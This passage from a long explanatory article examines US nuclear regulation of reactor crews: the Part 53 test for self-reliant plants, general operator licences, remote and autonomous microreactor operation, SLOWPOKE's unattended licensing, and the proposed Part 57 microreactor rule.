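The NRC staff paper *Risk-Informed and Performance-Based Human-System Considerations for Advanced Reactors* (2021), written to shape Part 53 and guide exemptions in the meantime, gives the reasoning behind the lighter class. The staff thought some existing rules might be unnecessary for a plant with very little radioactive material to release. They argued that a small hazard is the most reliable protection, because the hazard stays small even if equipment fails, the design is flawed, a maintenance worker makes a mistake or someone attacks the plant.

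The staff also distinguished passive systems, which can break, from inherent characteristics, which are properties of the reactor itself. In many designs, for example, the chain reaction weakens as the core heats up, an effect nobody can switch off. The paper quotes a 2020 report by Sandia National Laboratories, which concluded that with a passive safety system, human tasks may become a secondary check. The same report lists mechanical failure and malicious human action among the ways a passive system can fail.

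The 2021 paper discussed how to evaluate a plant with no licensed operators. Part 53 doesn't go that far. One obstacle is the Atomic Energy Act, which directs the NRC to license the people who operate reactors and to set uniform conditions for licensing them. The NRC cited the Act when it refused a suggestion that owners should certify their own operators. Instead, it created a general licence, which the rule itself grants to anyone who meets its conditions.

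### The test for a self-reliant plant

The test is in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities* (2026). The NRC must find that the design meets all five of these conditions:

1. The plant meets the safety criteria for accidents without reliance on human action for "credited event mitigation".
2. The probabilistic risk assessment, or another systematic evaluation, shows that the plant meets the criteria for every analysed event without relying on people to achieve acceptable mitigation.
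3. The analysis that divides safety functions among people, automation and plant features shows that no function required for safety relies on a credited human action.
4. The plant's response to the analysed events relies exclusively on safety features that credible human errors of commission or omission will not make unavailable, and that do not credibly need manual operation when equipment fails. Equipment that works through inherent characteristics, or that has engineered protections against human failures, can satisfy this condition.
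5. The assessment of credited human actions identifies no important human actions needed for appropriate defence in depth.

An error of omission is a failure to do something necessary, and an error of commission is a wrong action. Defence in depth means having several independent layers of protection, so that safety never depends on just one.

The safety criteria in the first condition concern harm to the public. For design-basis accidents, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026) limits the dose to a person at the edge of the area the owner controls to 25 rem over any two hours after the release begins. A limit of 25 rem also applies further out for the whole release. For other events, the plant must meet broader risk objectives that the NRC accepts. The NRC estimates that nobody at the boundary of Three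 Mile Island received more than about 100 millirem, or 1/250 of the limit. A plant could therefore lose much of its core and still stay within the dose limit, although Three Mile Island would have failed the first condition because people had to restore the cooling.

The commenters disagreed with the NRC mainly over whether to set a time limit. The Nuclear Energy Institute wanted human help to stop counting against a plant after a fixed period, and its comments suggested both seven days and 72 hours. It said few plants would qualify without such a limit. The NRC refused because an arbitrary period doesn't show that the plant has reached a safe end state on its own.

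I think the NRC's refusal is easy to defend, since a plant that overheats on the fourth day does need people.

The industry is also right that an owner could almost certainly get help to the site after several days. But that is an argument for keeping fewer people on shift and more on call, and the owner of an interaction-dependent plant can already make it in the plant's staffing plan. NuScale's 72 hours would not be enough for a plant to qualify as self-reliant, so NuScale would also have to prove its claim that a module can cool itself indefinitely.

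Tom Gurdziel, an individual commenter, suggested adding digital software and controls to the ways of meeting the fourth condition. The NRC declined, saying it wanted highly robust mechanisms such as inherent features or specially engineered protections against human error. In another reply, it wrote that applicants may meet the criteria through automation, inherent characteristics or some other method. The two replies are compatible if software may help run and protect the plant but doesn't count as protection against human error merely because it is automatic. Neither reply settles whether a software lock that blocks a dangerous command would count.

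The NRC softened the fifth condition after one commenter read the draft as requiring every layer of defence to work without people, and called that "excessive and likely impractical to achieve". The NRC agreed that this wasn't necessary and said it didn't want to discourage operators from adding to a plant's defences. An operator at a self-reliant plant may therefore provide an extra layer of protection, as long as the plant doesn't need it.

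Romney Duffey, another commenter, asked how anyone could decide how much redundancy was enough when risk assessments have limited capabilities and incomplete lists of scenarios. The NRC replied that it would judge each application separately, which doesn't really answer his question. All five conditions depend on the applicant's list of events, so the plant could need a person in an accident that the list omits.

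### What the general licence allows

A generally licensed reactor operator may work the controls of a self-reliant plant and direct other operators who hold the same kind of licence. The main differences from an individually licensed operator under Part 53 are:

| | Individually licensed operator | Generally licensed operator |
|---|---|---|
| Getting the licence | Applies to the NRC, which decides | Holds it on qualifying for the job |
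| Length | Six years, renewable | Until the person leaves the job |
| Examinations | NRC approves each one in advance | NRC approves the programme and may attend |
| Repeat examination | At least every 24 months | At an interval in the approved programme |
| Medical examination | Every two years | None |
| Keeping in practice | Must do the job itself | May use a simulator |

The owner must base training on an analysis of what the job requires, and trainees must work the controls of the plant or a suitable simulator. Anyone who fails a repeat examination comes off duty until they have retrained and passed. The owner sends the NRC a list of its operators every year. Drug and alcohol rules still apply, and the NRC can suspend an individual's licence.

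Although the safety analysis doesn't count on these operators' actions, they must be able to interpret the plant's data, evaluate emergency conditions, shut down the reactor, send out maintenance workers, carry out their part of the emergency plan and notify the authorities. One of them must directly supervise changes to the core, such as loading fuel, except during refuelling at a reactor that can refuel while running. In an emergency, one of them can approve a departure from the terms of the plant's licence if public safety immediately requires it.

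New York State opposed the new licence and wanted these operators to meet licensing and medical standards similar to those for other operators. The NRC replied that these operators would have minimal effect on safety. This is reasonable if the fourth condition holds, because then their credible mistakes cannot disable the plant's protection. If the NRC has misjudged a design on that point, it will also have relaxed its checks on the people most able to cause trouble.

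Other commenters thought the new licence was still too demanding. One argued that operators with no safety functions shouldn't need a full simulator programme. The NRC kept the programme, partly because the commenter's proposed alternative wouldn't have required NRC approval. The Nuclear Energy Institute saw little reduction in administrative work compared with individual licences. The NRC replied that the new licence doesn't require medical examinations, applications or renewals, and estimated that it would save a plant about $2 million. Those savings come from licensing, so a developer that wants a much smaller payroll would still need a staffing plan with fewer people.

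### Watching the reactor and shutting it down

A self-reliant plant's staffing plan must provide enough operators to monitor its fuelled reactors continually, and somebody must be responsible for the plant at all times. The rule sets no minimum number of operators for these plants. It also does not require the human factors analyses that interaction-dependent plants must use to support their crew size, although general human factors requirements still apply. The analysis that justifies a small crew at a self-reliant plant is therefore mostly an analysis of the reactor.

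Every licensed operator must be able to start an immediate shutdown from wherever they are working. The draft required this only at self-reliant plants. After a commenter pointed out that operators at other plants might also work away from the site, the NRC extended the requirement to both classes of plant.

The rule doesn't tie the operator to the site. The NRC wrote that a self-reliant plant may or may not have people on site continuously, and that an operator could hold a licence for several plants in different places if they had the same owner. It refused to issue licences covering a reactor model regardless of owner, because two owners could have different procedures and training for the same model. The staffing provisions set no limit on how many reactors one person may watch.

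Automatic systems may also adjust a reactor's power to follow demand for electricity, without a person approving each change. An automatic protection system, an automated control system or an operator must be able to refuse a demand immediately if it could threaten safe operation.

### An engineer on call

Both classes of plant must have engineering expertise available to the people on shift in all plant conditions. The engineer must be familiar with the plant and have either a degree in engineering, engineering technology or physical science, or a professional engineer's licence, but can be off site. The NRC's interim guidance treats response time as the time an off-site engineer takes to answer a request for help, or an on-site engineer takes to reach the operators.

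The Nuclear Energy Institute asked the NRC to drop the degree requirement, arguing that training had improved so much since Three Mile Island that it gave operators a better foundation than a degree. The NRC kept the requirement, citing its 1989 policy that some people on each shift need the deeper understanding that comes from a technical degree. The requirement is stricter than the NRC's decision on NuScale, where the staff concluded that nobody on shift needed a degree and that operators could call engineers.

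The NRC also said that the new role isn't equivalent to the shift technical advisor, because the engineer on call helps with events that the procedures and training don't cover. This leaves the same gap as at NuScale, since a crew that has misread the plant may not call. An applicant could go beyond the rule by giving the engineer live plant data and a duty to call the crew when the readings look odd.

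### Oklo, X-energy and TerraPower

Three developers took their designs to the NRC before Part 53 existed, and the one with the smallest reactor made the boldest staffing proposal. In March 2020, Oklo applied to build and run the Aurora, a microreactor producing 4 megawatts of heat and about 1.5 megawatts of electricity, at Idaho National Laboratory. It proposed to run the plant without licensed operators because the reactor would shut down and cool itself. With a crew of the size in the staffing table, the plant would have had about 13 licensed people per megawatt of electricity.

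The physical case was plausible, since an hour after shutdown the Aurora would have given off about 42 kilowatts of heat, roughly as much as two household boilers. Oklo's safety case centred on an analysis of the worst accident it considered credible. The NRC denied the application in January 2022, citing significant gaps in Oklo's information about possible accidents and the classification of safety systems and components. The denial left Oklo free to apply again and didn't settle whether the Aurora needed operators. The application would also have failed under Part 53, because the test for a self-reliant plant requires the same information.

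X-energy's case is closer to NuScale's. Its Xe-100 plant runs four gas-cooled reactors, each producing 80 megawatts of electricity, from one control room, an arrangement the old table doesn't cover. The safety case relies on a core that heats up slowly and on fuel particles whose coatings retain radioactive material at very high temperatures. The best outside evidence is the 2023 cooling test at China's HTR-PM, which has two reactors of a similar type, each running at the full power of an Xe-100 module during the test. The test supports the claim that a crew would have plenty of time, but determining how many people are needed to run four modules takes task analysis and crew tests.

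TerraPower has less to gain from a smaller crew. Its Natrium plant, planned for Kemmerer, Wyoming, has one sodium-cooled reactor producing 345 megawatts of electricity, or about 86 megawatts per person with a crew of four. Tanks of molten salt store heat between the reactor and the turbine, so the plant can change its electrical output while the reactor runs steadily. TerraPower therefore has grounds to argue that the people who run the turbine side aren't reactor operators. It would have to show that a mistake or fault on that side can't seriously disturb the reactor. Part 53 requires a licensed operator to monitor the plant whenever anyone works equipment that may affect the reactor's power, except during automatic load following.

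X-energy's first project, at a Dow site in Texas, and TerraPower's plant both use the older two-step process, in which the NRC issues a construction permit and later an operating licence. The NRC doesn't decide on staffing until the operating licence stage.

### Plants licensed under the older rules

The staffing table still applies to plants licensed under Parts 50 and 52. One commenter on Part 53 asked the NRC to extend general licences to operators at those plants, and the NRC replied that this was outside the scope of the rule. It has since proposed a broader 2026 rule to modernise reactor licensing, safety oversight and siting under Executive Order 14300, which is about reforming the agency. The NRC doesn't single out crew size in stating the proposal's aims, though it mentions further changes to make licensing more efficient. It has separately proposed new rules for microreactors, Part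 57.

### When a person starts the accident

People can start an accident even at a plant that needs nobody to limit one. The accident at SL-1, a small Army reactor in Idaho, is an example. On 3 January 1961, the reactor was shut down and three men were reassembling the equipment that moved its control rods. One of them lifted the central rod about 20 inches by hand. The power surged within milliseconds, and the resulting explosion killed all three. No operator could have limited the accident once it began, and little radioactive material spread beyond the site.

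The fourth condition for a self-reliant plant would rule out a reactor like SL-1, where the rods were the safety feature that kept the chain reaction off and one person defeated it with a single movement. Most of the other conditions would not clearly rule it out, because they concern whether the plant needs people to limit an accident. A modern designer would have to make that movement impossible, or design the core so that lifting one rod could not start the reactor. Part 53 also requires the analysed events to cover appropriate combinations of equipment failures and human errors, so an applicant can't assume that nobody will make such a mistake.

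An error that starts an event doesn't disqualify a plant by itself. The result depends on what else the error does:

| Human error | Effect | Likely result under the fourth condition |
|---|---|---|
| An operator raises the power too quickly | The core heats up, and its physics slows the chain reaction | Passes, if the analysis confirms this |
| A technician leaves a cover on the duct that removes decay heat | The reactor loses its passive cooling | Fails, unless the design prevents or tolerates it |
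| An operator reopens a line that an automatic system closed | Cooling water escapes | Fails, unless the design blocks the command or the plant can lose the water safely |

A made-up example shows why the link between the two matters. Suppose that people at a plant cause an upset once every ten years, and that passive cooling then fails one time in 10,000. A serious accident would happen about once in 100,000 years. If one in every 1,000 of those human errors also disabled the cooling, a serious accident would happen about once in 9,000 years. The fourth condition addresses this link, but it relies on the word "credible" without giving a number for it, so an applicant and a reviewer could reasonably disagree about whether a one-in-1,000 mistake is credible.

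The condition doesn't mention deliberate damage, which Part 53 covers in separate security requirements. A finding that a plant is self-reliant is therefore little evidence that it could withstand an insider who wants to harm it.

A plant similar to NuScale's would have difficulty qualifying for the lighter class under Part 53, because a crew that restored normal flow too early after an accident could restart the chain reaction. The owner would have to show that this mistake isn't credible, that the core would remain safe anyway, or that the controls prevent it. Otherwise, the owner could still justify a crew of three in an ordinary staffing plan, but each of the three would need an individual licence.

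## How a microreactor could run without an operator on site

Part 53 lets a self-reliant plant have nobody on site for long stretches, but the test for qualifying as self-reliant covers only accidents. In normal operation, somebody or something still has to start the reactor, match its output to demand, notice a failing sensor and decide whether to restart after a trip. At a conventional plant, the crew on shift does all of this. A developer who wants nobody on site has to rely on the physics of the core, software, a person elsewhere or someone who visits the site for each job.

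### Automatic, remote and autonomous

Developers use these words loosely, but the differences between them affect which rules apply. NRC staff defined them in *Technical, Licensing, and Policy Considerations for Factory-Fabricated Micro-Reactors*, an enclosure to SECY-24-0008, a paper they sent to the Commissioners in January 2024.

A task is automated if a machine does it "absent continuous input from an operator". Most reactor trips are automated in this sense. In remote operation, staff run reactors from a central location. The NRC staff's *Microreactor Activities Integration Tables* (2025), a planning document that is not agency policy, describes remote operators more exactly as people outside the site boundary who receive information from the plant and send it control signals.

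Autonomy is much more demanding. The staff took their definition from a 2017 paper by Mica Endsley, who studies how people work with automation. Under that definition, an autonomous system does its job independently of the operator, copes with "significant uncertainties for extended periods of time with limited or nonexistent communication", and makes up for failures without outside help. The staff said a reactor could achieve this with very little automation if its design were simple enough and its physics kept it safe. They warned that the nuclear industry has no agreed definition of autonomy and that some people assume it involves artificial intelligence.

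Here is how four harder cases come out under the staff's wording:

| Reactor | Automated? | Remote operation? | Autonomous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusts its power to demand, with operators in its control room | Yes | No | No |
| Runs while people in another city watch and send no commands | Yes | No, only remote monitoring | Only if it would manage with nobody watching |
| Takes commands from another city | Usually, for fine adjustments | Yes | Not if it needs the commands |
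| Restarts itself after a trip | Yes | No | Only if it can deal with whatever caused the trip |

Under the older rules, only licensed people may manipulate a reactor's "controls", the devices that directly affect its reactivity or power. A grid dispatcher in a utility's office who raised the output of the reactor in the first row would therefore need an operator's licence. The Atomic Energy Act requires the licence but doesn't define "controls", so the NRC can change the definition by regulation. Part 53 avoids the problem by allowing automatic load following.

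The second row will be rare in practice, because under Part 53 a licensed person monitoring the reactor remotely can always send at least a shutdown command. In the last row, a timer that restarted the reactor an hour after every trip would be automated but far from autonomous, because it would restart the reactor even if it were broken.

### How power follows demand

Reactivity measures how far the chain reaction is from balance. Power holds steady when reactivity is zero, rises when it is positive and falls when it is negative. In most microreactor designs, reactivity drops as the core warms, partly because hotter uranium captures more neutrons without splitting and partly because the core expands and more neutrons escape. This is negative temperature feedback. A simple model of it has two equations:

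$$C\,\frac{dT}{dt} = P - Q \qquad\qquad \rho = \rho_c + \alpha\,(T - T_0)$$

P is the heat the core makes, Q is the heat the plant takes away, and C is the energy needed to warm the core by one degree. T is the core's temperature, T₀ is a reference temperature, ρ is reactivity, ρ_c is the part of the reactivity that the control equipment sets, and α is the feedback, which is negative. The core can be steady only if P equals Q and ρ is zero. So it ends up making as much heat as the plant removes, and its final temperature depends only on the control setting.

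A core that makes 10 megawatts of heat might need 20 megajoules to warm by one degree, which is about right for 10 to 12 tonnes of hot graphite. In this example, each degree of warming lowers reactivity by 5 parts in 100,000. If the plant suddenly removes only 5 megawatts, the core at first warms by a quarter of a degree per second. With typical values for uranium fuel, the power falls to 5 megawatts in a little under two minutes, when the core is about 14 degrees hotter. The core is then still too warm, so the power keeps falling, to about 2.5 megawatts after four minutes. It then swings above and below 5 megawatts for most of an hour before settling, without anyone touching a control. A real plant would change its load more gradually, so its power would swing less.

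NASA and Los Alamos National Laboratory showed this in 2018 with KRUSTY, a small test reactor in Nevada meant for space missions. During a 28-hour run, the team varied the heat it drew from the core and simulated failures in the equipment that removed the heat. The reactor's power changed to match the heat removed, without anyone adjusting the controls. KRUSTY made only a few kilowatts, and its operators watched from a control room throughout.

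Feedback alone isn't enough to control the reactor, because it holds the fuel's average temperature steady but not the coolant's. If the fuel is at 700°C and the coolant at 600°C at full power, the gap shrinks to about 50 degrees at half power. The fuel returns to 700°C, so the coolant rises to 650°C, which may be too hot for the turbine. Xenon, a fission product that absorbs neutrons, also builds up for some hours after the reactor's power is reduced, which lowers the temperature.

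Feedback can also restart a reactor. If overheating alone has stopped the chain reaction, the core eventually cools and the reaction begins again. Engineers at China's small HTR-10 test reactor saw this when they stopped the coolant flow without inserting the control rods. The power returned at a low level and the reactor stayed safe, but keeping a reactor shut down requires something that absorbs neutrons.

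### Control drums, software and a separate trip

Many microreactors use a ring of control drums to control reactivity. These cylinders stand around the core, each with a neutron absorber along one side and a material that reflects neutrons along the other. Turning the absorber towards the core lowers reactivity, and turning it away raises it. Drums suit a reactor that has to fit on a truck because, unlike rods, they don't need space above the core. A spring can turn them to the shutdown position if their motors lose power. Drums also avoid the movement that caused the SL-1 accident, in which a man lifted a control rod by hand, but a drum that turns the wrong way still adds reactivity.

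Conventional software can control the drums. At start-up, it would turn them outward in small steps, pause after each one to measure how quickly the neutron count was rising, and turn them back if it was rising too fast. During normal running, it would compare the coolant's temperature with a target and turn the drums slightly to close the gap, much as a thermostat does. This would also damp the slow swings in the example above. If a fault occurred, it would follow rules that engineers had written in advance, such as lowering the power if a pump slowed.

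Software of this kind gives the same response to the same inputs, so engineers can test it branch by branch before the reactor runs. This is much harder for a controller that has learned from data. But the software only recognises the faults on its list, so it can't perform well under significant uncertainty, as Endsley's definition requires. The usual solution is to shut the reactor down whenever the readings match nothing on the list. This works well for safety if the reactor cools itself, but the customer loses power.

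The protection system that trips the reactor needs its own sensors, logic and wiring. If a temperature sensor sticks at a low reading, the control software will turn the drums outward to heat the core. A protection system that used the same sensor would get the same low reading and do nothing while the core heated up. With a separate sensor, it would trip the reactor regardless of the reading the control software was using.

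Sensors may be the weak point in running a microreactor without an operator on site. The NRC staff expected some of developers' biggest technical challenges to come from fitting instruments into cramped spaces that workers can barely reach. Heat and corrosive coolant shorten an instrument's life and make its readings less certain. A technician at a staffed plant can replace a drifting sensor the same day, but a sealed reactor a day's journey from the nearest technician needs spare sensors already installed.

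### What a remote centre needs

A person at a plant can hear a pump straining, feel a vibration or walk over and look. The NRC staff noted that this helps most when the instruments fail. A remote operator has only the instruments, so the plant needs overlapping ones, and probably cameras and microphones too. The staff intend to apply the NRC's control room design rule to any facility from which a reactor can be operated remotely. They haven't settled whether the reactor site would still need its own controls.

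The data link must also be reliable, and the plant must respond safely when the link fails. A link that works 99.9 percent of the time is down for almost nine hours a year, which could mean about a hundred five-minute dropouts. A reactor that shut down whenever it lost contact would do so about a hundred times a year. If it waited 30 minutes first, it would shut down only in outages longer than that. But the developer can allow a 30-minute wait only if nothing at the plant could need a person in that time.

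A remote operator is a poor basis for a safety analysis because a cut cable could disconnect them at any moment. The NRC staff therefore suggested that remotely operated reactors might have to meet criteria like those for self-reliant plants. In 2025 the staff were planning to adapt the self-reliant test for remote and autonomous proposals under the older rules, with fuller guidance to follow in 2027.

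A working link that carries wrong data is worse than a dead one because the fault can go unnoticed. For example, a frozen display looks the same as the display of a steady reactor. Time-stamping every reading, and having the plant shut itself down if the remote centre stops answering test messages, would deal with frozen data, but not with an attacker who sends plausible false readings.

Cyber security is harder for a remotely operated reactor because commands have to travel from less secure systems to more secure ones, while today's plants send data only in the opposite direction. NRC staff listed several kinds of attack, including ones that take control or lock out the real operators. The NRC's current cyber security rule doesn't mention remote operation, but it covers any data path that could harm safety or security functions, so an applicant would already have to protect the remote link.

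A designer can limit the damage from a successful attack by having the site accept only two remote commands, one to shut down the reactor and one to change its power within limits that on-site equipment enforces. An attacker who took control of the communications link could then cut off the customer's power but could not overheat the core. Cutting power to an Arctic village in January would still be a serious attack.

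A remote centre saves money mainly if each operator looks after many reactors. If one operator had 30, and each needed the operator for one hour-long call a month, the operator would be busy for 30 of the month's 720 hours, or 4 percent of the time. If the calls were unrelated, about one a month would come in while the operator was dealing with another. But a winter storm that cut power lines and data links across a region could produce ten calls in the same hour. The savings that Naranjo De Candido and colleagues estimated for remote fleets depend on the operator being able to keep up with the calls.

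Someone must also be able to get to the site. The reactor has to stay safe without local help until they arrive, so the safety analysis should account for their travel time, including possible weather delays. The NRC staff pointed out that with no operators on site, local backup may not be possible if remote control fails.

The staff also mentioned a cautious way to begin, in which the owner keeps a full crew at the site while a second crew works from the remote centre. This costs more than ordinary staffing, so nobody would do it for long. But the owner could record how often the on-site crew had to do something the remote crew couldn't, and use that record to ask for an exemption.

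### What developers plan and what anyone has shown

Developers propose two main arrangements, one with staff on site and one with staff at a remote operations centre. Westinghouse's eVinci would make about 5 megawatts of electricity. Sealed pipes of liquid metal carry heat out of its core without pumps, and drums control the reaction. The company wants to build each reactor in a factory and take it back there after eight or more years. In late 2024 the NRC approved the digital logic platform that Westinghouse intends to use for eVinci, which the company presented as a step towards autonomous operation. The approval does not extend to running a site without staff.

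Radiant's Kaleidos is smaller, at about 1 megawatt, and the company hopes it will replace diesel generators. Nuclear Engineering International's *Microreactors and accelerating change* describes a similar plan for reactors like the one Hadron Energy proposes. They would arrive by truck as closed units, be operated remotely and be removed at the end of their lives.

According to the NRC staff, developers have proposed in meetings with the agency to go beyond remote control, with automatic load following, a shift technical advisor at a remote location, and no licensed operators except during start-up. The Nuclear Energy Institute speculated that some microreactors might need operators only for work such as the first start-up, testing and moving fuel. It expected early designs to respond to the grid automatically, but probably without artificial intelligence.

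In November 2022, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards opposed unsupervised operation no matter how much automation a reactor has. The NRC staff thought the Commission might have to decide whether a person must oversee a reactor even if safety doesn't require it, for example to maintain public confidence. The Commission's decision on SECY-24-0008, recorded in the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2025), did not resolve that question. It settled three matters about loading fuel and testing reactors in factories but did not address remote or autonomous operation.

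Demonstrations lag well behind the plans. In 2025 the Department of Energy started a programme that aimed to have at least three test reactors critical (sustaining a chain reaction) by 4 July 2026. In November 2025 the start-up Valar Atomics reached criticality with a test core at a Los Alamos facility in Nevada, where laboratory staff ran it from a control room. The test was a useful check of the core physics, but the core made almost no heat, so the test couldn't show load following or self-cooling. Radiant chose DOME, a converted containment building at Idaho National Laboratory, for Kaleidos's first test at full power. That will test the heat removal, but with plenty of laboratory staff close by.

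Evidence that a microreactor can run with nobody on site would be a log of thousands of hours at power under those conditions, listing every time someone had to intervene and how long they took to arrive. The NRC staff wrote in 2024 that there was very little operating experience with remote nuclear plants.

### Canada's SLOWPOKE reactors

SLOWPOKE-2, a Canadian research reactor that produces 20 kilowatts of heat and no electricity, is licensed to run unattended. According to World Nuclear News' *CNL to refuel Slowpoke reactor*, eight SLOWPOKE reactors went to universities and research centres. Canadian Nuclear Laboratories, which supplied them, told the outlet that SLOWPOKE-2 was the only reactor in the world considered safe enough to be licensed for unattended operation. The claim is the supplier's, but the design makes it believable.

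The Royal Military College of Canada has run a small reactor in Kingston, Ontario, since 1985. The core sits in a sealed container under 4.4 metres of water and cools by natural convection. An hour after shutdown, it gives off about 200 watts of heat. The core also has very little spare reactivity. The limit was 4 parts in 1,000 until 2023, when the college asked to raise it to 4.3. In uranium fuel, a chain reaction can run away in a fraction of a second only if reactivity exceeds about 6.5 parts in 1,000. Below that, power rises slowly enough for temperature feedback to stop it. In *A Licence Renewal* (2023), staff of Canada's regulator, the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC), concluded that no credible event could cause a significant radioactive release.

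The record is good. The college reported no events to the CNSC between 2013 and January 2023. Inspectors made nine visits and found some breaches, for example in training and document control, all of low safety significance. The original fuel lasted until 2021. When the operating licence came up for renewal in 2023, CNSC staff recommended another ten years. The college said in the Royal Military College of Canada's *Application for the Renewal of the Non-Power Reactor Operating Licence* (2023) that it would welcome a 20-year licence. The licence now runs to 2043, according to the CNSC's *Royal Military College of Canada SLOWPOKE-2 research reactor*. A similar reactor in Montréal, running since 1976, is licensed to 2033.

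Ten years without an event at one reactor is compatible with an underlying rate of up to about three events a decade, so the reactor's physics is better evidence than its operating record. One intervenor in the 2023 renewal argued that the proposed operating limits left out four items that mattered to the control of reactivity.

"Unattended" here means that the operators can leave the reactor running, but it still has many operators. In 2022 it had six certified operators, all qualified to run it in automatic mode and three also in manual mode. The college has three employees who work directly on the reactor, or 150 per megawatt of heat, though nobody has tried to reduce that number because the reactor exists for teaching and research. Staff do weekly maintenance, which includes measuring the spare reactivity. They may not open the sealed container, and specialists from Canadian Nuclear Laboratories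 do the nuclear maintenance.

The backup shutdown method also depends on people. If the control rod fails or nobody can enter the reactor room, the operators can send capsules of cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, into the core through the tubes that normally carry samples. This local backup doesn't need a data link, but an empty site would have no one to use it.

SLOWPOKE shows that a regulator will let operators leave a running reactor unattended if the reactor is small enough and can't gain much reactivity. It is much weaker evidence for a 10-megawatt microreactor, which is 500 times as powerful. Such a reactor also needs more spare reactivity to run for years without refuelling, whereas a SLOWPOKE-2 can run at full power for only about a day at a stretch. According to the Royal Military College of Canada's *Canada & SLOWPOKE*, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited built a larger demonstration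 reactor meant for district heating, rated at 2 to 10 megawatts. The company hoped to offer an alternative to oil and diesel in remote places, but no commercial fleet followed.

### Work that still needs people

Someone has to bring a factory-built reactor into operation. In June 2025 the NRC approved the position that such a reactor can travel with fuel inside if built-in features prevent a chain reaction, and that operation begins when someone removes those features. The amount of other work depends on the design. The NRC's *Nth-of-a-Kind Microreactor Licensing and Deployment Considerations* (2025) distinguishes self-contained reactors, which arrive in one or more containers and need little site preparation, from core modules that workers must connect to a building and generating equipment.

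In many plans, refuelling happens off site. The owner replaces the whole module after several years, generally less than ten, and ships the old one away. The site may then hold two fuelled modules for a time, one of them recently shut down and still giving off decay heat. Workers have to lock the old core so that it can't restart and prepare it for transport. The NRC staff estimated that half a day at full power would probably produce enough radioactive material that a module would need the stricter class of transport package.

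Maintenance may be the hardest job to remove. Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory studied an unattended nuclear plant as early as 1960. According to the NRC staff's summary, the idea depended on safety systems reliable enough to need no regular maintenance, and so required a simple design. If modern microreactors needed weekly visits, as SLOWPOKE does, and two technicians spent a day at each, a fleet of 20 would need 40 person-days of work a week. That is eight people, not counting travel, far fewer than the 400 licensed operators that 20 separate plants would need under the old staffing table. The savings look real if the reactors are close together, but they shrink quickly if each visit requires a chartered plane.

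A microreactor site without operators still needs people if other rules require them. A traditional fire brigade has five members, so staffing five shift rotations takes 25 people if none of them also does another job. Several potential applicants want smaller brigades, and the NRC staff linked the issue to Part 53. Security is a similar problem. Developers have proposed some remote monitoring, but a camera can only show an intruder, and guards or police still have to arrive before the intruder does any damage.

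After a trip with a known, harmless cause, such as a lost data link, it may be enough for software to confirm that temperatures are normal and the control drums respond before restarting the reactor. Restarting after an unexplained trip takes more judgement, because the sensor that triggered it could be faulty or could be the only one reading correctly. A remote operator can compare readings and call an engineer, but someone has to visit the site to check for a leak or a loose connection. An owner under pressure to restore a town's heating would be tempted to restart before the cause is known, so it is safest to keep the reactor off until a person has explained the trip. Customers would need another source of power in the meantime, which for most remote sites means keeping the diesel generators.

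## The proposed microreactor rule and the objections to it

Part 53 allows a reactor site with nobody on it, but the NRC wrote that rule for reactors of every size. In May 2026 it proposed another rule, 10 CFR Part 57, for small, simple reactors that companies want to build in large numbers. An applicant could propose remote or autonomous operation under Part 57 without asking for an exemption. The NRC explains the proposal in the preamble to *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026).

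The rule was still a proposal in autumn 2026. Public comments closed on 15 June. A 2025 executive order required the NRC to issue the final version by 23 November 2026, and the NRC proposed that it take effect 30 days after publication. The NRC missed the order's February deadline for the proposal by more than two months, so the final rule could be late too. Its details could also change.

The NRC hopes to issue operating licences within 6 to 12 months of accepting a complete application. One application could cover any number of reactors of essentially the same design, and the applicant could name a large region instead of particular sites. The agency's cost analysis assumes 2,235 applicants over 40 years. A staffing arrangement that the NRC accepts once could therefore end up in use at many reactors.

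### Which reactors could use it

The rule has no power limit. Instead, a design must meet two entry criteria:

- In an accident, the most exposed member of the public outside the site would receive a dose below 1 rem.
- The reactor contains no more than 10 metric tons of thorium, uranium and plutonium in total.

The applicant must also show that the design has six attributes: control of the chain reaction, heat removal, retention of radioactive material, shielding, control of routine releases, and security built into the design. The chain reaction must weaken as the temperature rises, and passive systems must keep the reactor cool if the main cooling fails.

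The dose limit is much stricter than the 25 rem that Part 53 allows in a design-basis accident. But applicants would set the site boundary using their own accident analysis, so extra land can make up for a larger release. Suppose an analysis gives 4 rem at 100 metres, and the dose falls with distance to the power of 1.5, a rough figure for a plume near the ground. Moving the boundary out to about 250 metres would reduce the dose there to 1 rem without changing the reactor.

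The NRC acknowledges that even a large conventional reactor could meet a dose limit on a big enough site, and it added the fuel limit partly for that reason. It calculated that large water-cooled reactors start a cycle with 71 to 154 metric tons of fuel. Among the other designs it examined, one large molten salt reactor had about 43 tons and the rest had 9.3 or less. Two small modular pressurized-water reactors had less than 10 tons, so the fuel limit by itself would not confine the rule to microreactors.

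Fuel mass also doesn't predict decay heat well, because decay heat depends on power. An hour after shutdown, ten tons of fuel that had been producing 25 megawatts of heat per ton would give off about 2.6 megawatts. At 100 megawatts per ton, which some advanced designs reach, the same mass would give off about 10 megawatts. The NRC asked the public whether a limit on how fast the reactor heats up would work better. Several stakeholders had already asked it to drop the fuel limit and rely on the dose alone.

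### Two kinds of worst case

An applicant could use either of two methods to show that it meets the dose limit. It could calculate the dose from a maximum hypothetical accident, which assumes a severe release that is physically possible, however unlikely. Or it could calculate the dose from a maximum credible accident, which leaves out unrealistic assumptions and is based on what could credibly happen at its own plant. The second method takes more analysis but can justify a smaller site and fewer components that need the strictest treatment. Two identical reactors could end up with different site boundaries, and the NRC would accept both.

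Both methods include pessimistic assumptions, for example that one piece of safety equipment fails, the weather is unfavourable, and a member of the public stays in the worst place throughout.

The hypothetical accident suits a plant without operators because, if the assumed release is worse than any that could really happen, nobody has to work out how an operator, a sensor or software could cause a release. But the analysis may assume that a barrier leaks at its maximum permitted rate, and so still mostly works. A control fault that overheated the barrier could make it leak faster than that.

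Software matters more in the credible-accident method because the applicant decides which events are credible. The analysis will leave out any software fault that nobody thinks of.

### Licensing the people

Part 57 would divide plants into two classes by whether they need operator action to stay below the same 1 rem limit. An operator-independent facility needs none, and its operators could hold a general licence like the one in Part 53. An operator-dependent facility needs at least one operator action, so the NRC would license each of its operators individually.

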